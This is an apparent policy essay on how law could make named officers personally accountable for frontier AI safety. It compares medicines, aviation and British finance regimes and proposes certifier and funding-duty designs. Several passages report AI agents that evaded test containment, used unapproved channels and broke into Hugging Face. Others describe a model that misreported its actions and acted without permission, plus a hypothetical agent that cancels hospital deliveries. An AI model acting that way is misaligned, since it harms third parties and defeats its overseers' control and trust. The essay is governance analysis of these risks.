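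An AI safety officer who writes to the chief executive that a model is too dangerous to release would probably have this protection. The protection is less certain for an officer who only declines to approve the model, because the section protects disclosures. An officer should therefore put the reasons for a refusal in writing.

Cooley writes that New York's original Act contained similar protections and that the amendment removed them. But S6953-B, the bill that Hochul signed, has no such section, so Cooley may have been describing an earlier draft. New York's general labour law partly fills the gap. It protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That fits a safety officer's refusal quite well, although the officer would have to sue after losing the job.

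### Roles without penalties in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that these companies can use to show they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, divides responsibility in more detail than any of the other AI instruments. A signatory must allocate four tasks: overseeing the management of serious risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. Under the code, the allocation is presumed to be good enough if a board committee does the overseeing, executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates, and a different executive, such as a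 chief risk officer, does the monitoring. That executive must not also run the business activities that create the risk.

This resembles aviation, where the person who monitors compliance should be independent of the departments they check. The code also commits signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An AI safety officer could cite that commitment when a budget request fails.

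However, the people in these roles do not owe the duties personally. The signatory chooses them without a regulator's approval. The AI Act's fines for model providers fall on the company and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code, an executive who owns a risk and neglects it answers only to the employer.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It calls for an internal team, a board committee and an outside auditor at each company. Trump described the commitments as morally binding. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal called them unenforceable because a company could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

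Blumenthal is right that nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord itself. But a company that tells the public it has an effective safety committee when it doesn't may be deceiving customers or investors. The fraud claim that survived longest in the SolarWinds case was about a statement on the company's website. In a similar claim over the accord, the people at risk would be those who approved the false statement, whether or not they were responsible for safety.

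Titles that the companies create themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, carry no statutory duty of their own.

### AI under the British senior managers regime

The senior manager in charge of lending at a British bank is already personally accountable for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches, including when the bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The head of operations usually answers for the bank's technology and the chief risk officer for its risk controls. In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked in a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, whether to create a separate senior role for AI. Most respondents thought the existing structure was sufficient, and the regulators did not create one.

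A single AI manager would give regulators someone who understood the subject, and would stop colleagues from each assuming that another was watching the software. But banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, trading and customer service, and one person could not know all of those businesses well. The head of lending might also leave the lending model to the AI manager, although using it was a lending decision. The regulators' choice keeps responsibility with the person who benefits from using AI and can stop using it.

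That choice leaves it unclear what the person must do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that about three-quarters of British financial firms used AI, and criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers before AI causes harm. The committee also urged the government to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers as critical to the financial system. Designation would place duties on those companies rather than on named people within them.

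Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, led a review of how AI could change retail finance over the longer term, which came out in July. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. They help managers compare their firm with others, but they carry less weight than guidance on the legal test. A tribunal still has to decide whether a manager's steps were reasonable in their circumstances.

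Lawyers still complain that it is unclear what "reasonable steps" means for AI. Suppose a bank buys a lending model from an outside supplier, and the head of lending has it tested in January with good results. The supplier updates the model in March, and by May it is wrongly rejecting applicants from one part of the country. Nobody at the bank can explain why, because the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. The penalty on Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, suggests that relying on the supplier's assurances would not be enough. But a small bank can't analyse the inner workings of a model that even the developer only partly understands.

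The head of lending could reasonably check decisions as they come out, insist on notice of updates, repeat the tests after each update and keep the old system ready. A manager who did all this could probably defend herself even if the problem took a few weeks to find. If the bank learned of the update only from a newspaper, she would have to explain why the contract allowed that.

The regime covers firms that use AI in financial services, but not the executives of a frontier developer that only sells a model to a bank.

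### Prison under the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Act also covers some AI chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share what the chatbot produces. Companies that break the law can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

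The Act makes managers criminally liable in two situations:

- **Information.** When Ofcom demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that the company complies. If the company then commits an offence, for instance by giving false answers, the named manager is guilty too if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who didn't know that the company had named them has a defence.
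- **Children's safety.** If Ofcom finds that a company has broken its duties to protect children, it can order specific changes. It is a crime to disobey some of these orders without a reasonable excuse, and a manager can be convicted as well for consent, connivance or neglect, as under British health and safety law.

The government added the second offence in 2023 after almost 50 Conservative MPs threatened to vote for something broader. Technology companies and their trade body, techUK, objected that the threat of prison would discourage investment in Britain and lead platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe. The objection about deleted posts rests on the same reasoning as the worry that a liable officer will block too much. Parliament reduced that danger by making it a crime to disobey an order from Ofcom, so managers know what Ofcom wants before they can commit the offence. The effect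 on investment is much harder to check, because companies weigh many other things when deciding where to open an office, and those that oppose a law have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

The information offence makes a named manager responsible for ensuring that the company answers the regulator truthfully, which almost anyone senior enough to be named has the power to do. It does not make the manager answerable for whether a chatbot is safe.

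### The proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant supervision. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on the incident on 30 September and argued that developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told senators that agents now work too fast for detailed human supervision and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An executive trying to prove that they had supervised an agent would therefore have to rely largely on another AI system.

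Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent and it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not implement reasonable safeguards. Without the words "reason to know", a developer could avoid liability by not testing its agents. State and federal attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

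Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". This goes further than the terms MeriTalk describes, which apply to developers and operators but do not designate a post inside the company. Prosecutors would have to show which executive was personally involved, as they do now for other company crimes, and this could be difficult in a large laboratory. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley spoke mostly of making corporations and users liable.

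The conservative site RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the idea to holding a car maker liable because robbers used its car to escape. It argued that the people who commit a hack should answer for it and that heavy liability would hold America back against China. The comparison works when a person uses an AI model to commit a crime, but it is weaker for the Hugging Face attack. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed its models for "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in that attack. Nobody had told the agents to break in, so nobody could be punished under a rule that covers only people who intended a hack.

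The bill had not become law by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. RedState thought it unlikely to advance so late in the session, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that a separate group of senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a law that would require companies to show that they take reasonable precautions. Reuters thought that proposal unlikely to pass too. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

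Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, under general law rather than a new statute. He asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Any ruling against Altman would come after the events, and lawyers would argue over what he controlled.

The advocates all have interests of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong. Hawley, Murphy and Uthmeier hold elected office, and prison for technology bosses attracts more press attention than a rule about who signs a test report. Hawley also opposes the industry's requests for an exemption from competition law and for a role in writing its own rules, and a liability bill gives him an alternative to offer. Companies have reasons to prefer a federal law that binds only the company, since part of the plan Reuters described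 would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

Dickinson Wright, a law firm that advises businesses using AI agents and gains clients when they worry, warns that one large AI provider's terms now make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can decide which company pays, but it cannot relieve a British senior manager of the duty to take reasonable steps. A bank's head of lending could therefore be personally answerable for a model whose developer has disclaimed all responsibility.

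## What would a personal duty on an AI safety officer have to look like?

No AI law yet makes a named person answer for whether a frontier model is safe, so a legislature that wanted such a duty would have to adapt one from another industry. The Qualified Person's duty in medicines is the obvious starting point because a product can't be released without that person's signature, though the reasons this works in medicines mostly don't hold for AI.

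### Why an AI model is not a batch of tablets

A medicines authority licenses a drug before a Qualified Person certifies batches of it for sale. No authority grants a comparable licence for an AI model. The developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed them. An AI safety officer who certified models would therefore have to do the Qualified Person's job and also the authority's, which is to judge whether the product itself is acceptable.

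The written thresholds leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers of risk. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", of which test scores are only part. It treats one round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Most of the tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, are still exploratory. An officer could certify that the company had followed this process, but anyone would find it very hard to prove later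 that the certificate was wrong.

The company can also change the standard. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. In August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both may be justified, because the technology moves quickly and thresholds go out of date, but an officer cannot rely on a threshold that the company is free to lower. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised its sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance, meaning how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked.

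Apart from ageing, tablets also don't change after they leave the factory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers update a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, almost every week. Ball concludes that regulators should supervise the company rather than the individual model. Under his proposal, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

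Ball's argument favours a role like aviation's accountable manager, whose duty covers the whole organisation. But a certificate for a changing product is still possible if it states what would make it invalid. OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. For models under the EU's AI Act, it plans to reassess the risk if further training materially changes what the model can do, if new connections to its other systems materially raise the risk, or after a serious incident. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, though customers may keep using the old one.

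Few people could do the job. EU law lists the degrees and experience a Qualified Person needs, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so even the best candidate would know less about the product than a pharmacist knows about paracetamol. A legislature could accept experience in place of a degree, as the European Community did in 1975 for people already doing the Qualified Person's work. Most people with that experience probably gained it at the AI developers, so a regulator would have to recruit its investigators from the same small group.

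### Harm before any release

A faulty batch of medicine harms nobody while it is in quarantine, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warned of this in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), and it happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the models off the internet, but agents that were stuck on difficult tasks got around these controls and communicated through unapproved channels. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI had no plans to release it, so a duty to certify models before release would not have applied to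 it.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests.

OpenAI was not running its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because engineers had studied the incident by then and knew what to look for.

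If a law had required a named officer to approve the July restart, that officer would probably have approved it, because the May warning had not reached the people in charge. An AI safety officer therefore needs a right to information as well as the power to approve. The company would have to tell the officer about any sign that a model had escaped its limits, and an employee who withheld one would be at fault rather than the officer.

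OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported in November that the company could now cut off a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. It also reported that OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after another model got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

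No safety officer can be awake for every alert, so a sensible law would let whoever is on duty stop a run and would protect them from punishment if the alert turned out to be false. It would require the officer's signature only to restart the run.

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No person had ordered the attack, so a personal duty would have to concern the precautions that people took.

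### Three designs

A legislature could adapt the Qualified Person, the accountable manager or the British senior managers regime. The table gives one workable version of each.

| | Certifier | Chief executive with a duty to fund | Managers with mapped duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they sign? | A certificate for one version of a model, before each defined stage | A yearly statement, and a reply to each request from the safety officer | A statement of their own responsibilities, when they take the post |
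| What is the standard? | Thresholds that the company filed with the regulator before testing began | Pay for what the safety officer requires, or stop the activity | The steps a competent person in that post would take |
| Who may override? | Only the regulator, on appeal | A board committee can reduce a request, with written reasons that go to the regulator | The chief executive, who also has mapped duties |
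| How does the law protect the safety officer? | The company needs the regulator's approval to remove or replace them | They have no veto and limited liability, and the regulator hears of a removal before it happens | They may report to the regulator, and a written objection counts in their favour |
| Who investigates? | Inspectors, using a register of certificates and refusals | Inspectors, using a log of requests and replies | The regulator, starting from the map after a failure |

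Certification needs to start well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides its protections into three stages: research, internal deployment (when the company's own staff use a model) and external deployment. A law could require the safety officer to sign a certificate before a model enters each stage, before a run restarts after a safety stop, and before any change large enough to invalidate the earlier tests. The certificate would identify the model's version, its safeguards, the systems it may connect to and the conditions that would end the approval.

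The certifier would mostly judge a safety case, like the one BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod aircraft. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has adopted safety cases. Signing one is much like a Qualified Person deciding whether there is good reason to rely on other people's work. A safety case can miss a serious hazard, as the Nimrod's did, so the certifier would need staff who could test its claims.

OpenAI's internal procedure comes close to this design but leaves the release decision with the company's leadership. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees its decisions. With a legal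 certifier, the leadership could no longer reject advice against a release.

The appeal to the regulator is the hardest part to get right. If the regulator takes six months to decide, the company has in practice lost the appeal, because its model will be out of date by then. But a regulator that has only two days will probably defer to whichever side has the better experts, which will usually be the company.

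The chief executive should have a duty to fund AI safety work, because it is expensive and no safety officer can order spending on that scale alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and the tests that went wrong were not part of that work. Whoever controls the budget should answer for a choice like that.

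A duty to pay for what the safety officer wants or stop the activity gives the chief executive a way out that doesn't put outsiders at risk. If the law required the chief executive to pay in every case, an anxious officer could bankrupt the company. The board committee can deal with excessive requests. The duty also applies continuously, so it covers testing and weekly updates without anyone having to define a stage.

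The duty's effect depends largely on whether chief executives take the penalty seriously. For a founder worth billions, the penalty would have to be a suspension or a ban rather than a fine. A founder who controls the board also controls the committee that hears disputes with the safety officer, so the committee should send the regulator the reasons for its decisions.

OpenAI's governance framework makes two of its companies responsible for compliance, one in the United States and one in Ireland. It also lists seven posts or groups that may propose changes to it, from the general counsel to the head of safety systems, but it does not identify any individual who answers for a particular release. A British-style map of managers' duties might make the head of research answerable for training runs, the head of security for containment, the head of safety systems for tests and the head of product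 for releases.

This design suits a large company because nobody has to understand everything. But a warning can be missed because neither of two officers is responsible for it, as happened in May. A map would therefore need to name the person who must make sure that one team's odd observation reaches the others, which most banks' maps would not do.

"Reasonable steps" would also be as unclear for AI developers as it already is for British banks that use AI. Unless the regulator published worked examples first, companies would learn the standard from the first few people it punished.

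Whichever design a legislature chooses, the people who establish the cause of an incident should be separate from those who decide on penalties. Otherwise, engineers will bring lawyers to interviews. After the July breach, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Neither could punish anybody, which probably made it easier for staff to talk to them.

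### A failed test five days before launch

Suppose a developer's own rules allow a model to go beyond what the user has authorised in at most 10 of 1,000 test tasks. Five days before the planned launch, the safety team reports that the model did so in 30. The product team thinks the tests are unrealistic and has a new filter that it expects to catch most of the unauthorised actions. Retesting the model with the filter would take three weeks, and a rival is about to launch. The chief executive wants to go ahead.

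Thirty is too far above ten to be bad luck. The test may still be unfair, and somebody should check. But the company has a motive to prefer that explanation because it would let the company keep to its schedule, just as a medicines company hopes to find a laboratory error.

Suppose the model goes on sale on the Monday, whatever the route. A year later, a customer asks an agent running on it to tidy up some overdue orders. The agent enters a hospital's purchasing system without permission and cancels deliveries, and patients come to harm.

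**If the safety officer is a certifier,** she decides whether the company can release the model. If she refuses, she enters the test result and her reasons in the register. The chief executive can then wait three weeks, appeal, or ask her to certify a version that has no access to outside systems, which she might well accept.

If the regulator allows the appeal and the harm follows, the safety officer is not personally liable. The chief executive is accountable only for the honesty of the evidence he sent. The regulator made the mistake, but this design includes no personal sanction for its officials.

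If the safety officer signs because of the filter, she is at serious legal risk. An investigator would ask whether she had good reason to rely on something nobody had tested, and she would have none. The chief executive who pressed her to sign could produce her certificate in his own defence. She would need a record to prove the pressure, and people rarely put that kind of pressure in writing.

Under a duty to fund, the chief executive decides what to do when the safety officer writes to him that the model has missed its threshold and needs a three-week retest. He must either pay for the retest and hold the launch, or persuade the board committee that the filter is enough. If he launches without doing either, he breaks the law that day, and the regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

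When the harm occurs, the log holds the safety officer's letter, the chief executive's reply and any reasons the committee gave. Nobody has to prove that a retest would have saved the hospital's deliveries. The Helios Airways prosecution in Cyprus failed because prosecutors could not prove that kind of causal link. The safety officer has to explain herself only if she misreported the result or never asked for the retest. If the committee agreed with the chief executive, he has a much better defence, and the committee members must explain their decision.

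If responsibilities are mapped to individual managers, the chief executive decides after a meeting, and the minutes are the main record. The head of safety systems reported the failed test, and has a good defence if the report was clear. The head of security told the meeting, without evidence, that the filter would work, which is roughly what Carlos Abarca did at TSB. The head of product proposed the launch knowing about the failed test, and the chief executive agreed to it. Each of the four can blame one of the others, and the regulator has to prove separately what each should have done, by which time one or two may have left.

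They might all argue that the decision was reasonable by industry standards because rivals launched models with similar results and similar filters. That would help them but should not settle the matter. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat breached the duty of care by having no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The judgment depended on how cheap a radio was compared with the cargo lost without it. The comparison here is between a three-week delay, which is expensive for an AI developer, and cancelled deliveries to a hospital, which are also expensive.

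With weekly updates, the company has changed the model about fifty times by the time of the harm, and the version that entered the hospital's system may behave quite differently from the one that failed the test. The certifier could argue that her certificate had lapsed, and the question would become who let an uncertified version stay on sale. The managers could also blame whoever approved the updates. The updates would not help the chief executive much, because his duty to fund would not have lapsed.

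### A refusal that no law required

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the launch had been only days or weeks away. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often shown new models.

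GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without help. But it was less honest in telling users what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the latter. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

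These reports attribute the decision to the company. Jain explained it in public but did not claim to have made it. Under OpenAI's published procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the leadership would have accepted or rejected it. The company has not said whether that happened, what the group recommended, or whether anyone senior wanted to launch. We therefore can't conclude from this decision whether a safety officer can prevail when a chief executive disagrees, because the two may have agreed.

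*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. Developers have strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to excite investors, and replies that investors have been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, because after the summer's incidents a launch that went wrong in October would have hurt it more than one that went wrong in May.

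The standard is also unclear. The public explanations mostly compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If a certifier's only standard were "no worse than the last one", a poor model on sale would make it easy to approve another poor one. The standard has to be a fixed level that the company chooses before it sees the results.

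A company can also develop a refused model further and submit it again, which it can't do with a refused batch of tablets. Jackson reports that OpenAI will keep using the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6. That is reasonable, since more training may fix the faults. But a law would have to stop a company from making a small change, renaming the model and asking a different officer to sign. The easiest way is to record the refusal in the file of every later version built on the same base.

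OpenAI might have reached the same decision even with a personal duty in force. But the regulator would have had a named person's reasons, the threshold and the test results, and anyone who wanted to release the model a month later would have had to address them.

### Objections

Candidates are scarce, and liability could make them scarcer, as it did independent directors in India. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a law might require no more than a few dozen officers and deputies, and the companies can afford to pay them well. A clear standard of fault would probably help recruitment more than higher pay would. Ball proposes giving developers legal protection if they meet a higher standard of care. A legislature could similarly protect officers from punishment if they followed the filed procedure and reported honestly, even if the model later does harm. It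 is harder to find officers whose future careers don't depend on the companies they restrain. A regulator could offer them jobs afterwards, though it would pay much less.

Officers may also protect themselves by producing paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. AI developers could easily do the same by running another hundred tests that they expect a model to pass and filing the results.

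Requiring fewer documents would help, provided they included what the company would rather leave out. Kierans and colleagues recommend recording how a developer weighed the risks and why. A law could go further and require the officer to set out the best evidence against release in every certificate. An officer who left out a failed test would then have made a false statement, which is much easier to prove than a bad judgement. Kierans and colleagues also point to research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that good records of this kind reduce a company's liability, so the officer's wish for protection can be useful.

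The threat of prosecution may make people less candid. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. If one of its executives had faced prosecution over those warnings, the company's lawyers would probably have advised it to publish much less. Staff who had seen something odd in May might also have kept quiet.

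A law can reduce this problem by protecting people who report and punishing those who conceal, as aviation does. AI developers also have evidence that airlines lack, in the stored records of what their agents wrote and did. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the breach from such records, which exist whether or not anybody confesses. The law would have to require companies to keep them. It would also have to deal with managers who conceal a problem by not running a test they suspect would go badly. If companies filed a list of tests with the regulator in advance, the regulator could see when one was skipped.

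Developers might move abroad to avoid the duty, but they could not escape all of it, because a country can require a certificate for any model sold to its residents, just as the EU does for imported medicines. OpenAI itself wants common rules. On 30 November it proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not lose out commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI may prefer rules that bind companies and spare their executives, but having asked for common rules, it would find it awkward to threaten to leave.

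A rule about sales does not address harm during training. OpenAI's provider in the EU is its Irish company, whose directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. If EU law required that company to have a named officer, that person could block a sale in Europe but might have no power over an experiment in California. Only the country where a model is trained can put that duty on someone able to stop the training.

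The last objection is that chief executives would be glad to have a safety officer to blame. In the invented case, the certifier who gave way under pressure was the first person an investigator would question, and the chief executive held her certificate. A certifier regime that does not cover the chief executive would make it easier to shift blame than it is now. The funding duty avoids this problem because the decision on record is the chief executive's, but it gives the safety officer no veto.

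A legislature could combine the two by requiring the chief executive to countersign every certificate. He would confirm that he had given the safety officer the money, time and information she asked for, and that nobody had threatened her job. He would not need to understand the tests to know whether this was true, and he could not claim later that an expert had reassured him. A chief executive who had refused to pay for a three-week retest could not honestly sign, and the launch would need his signature as well as hers.
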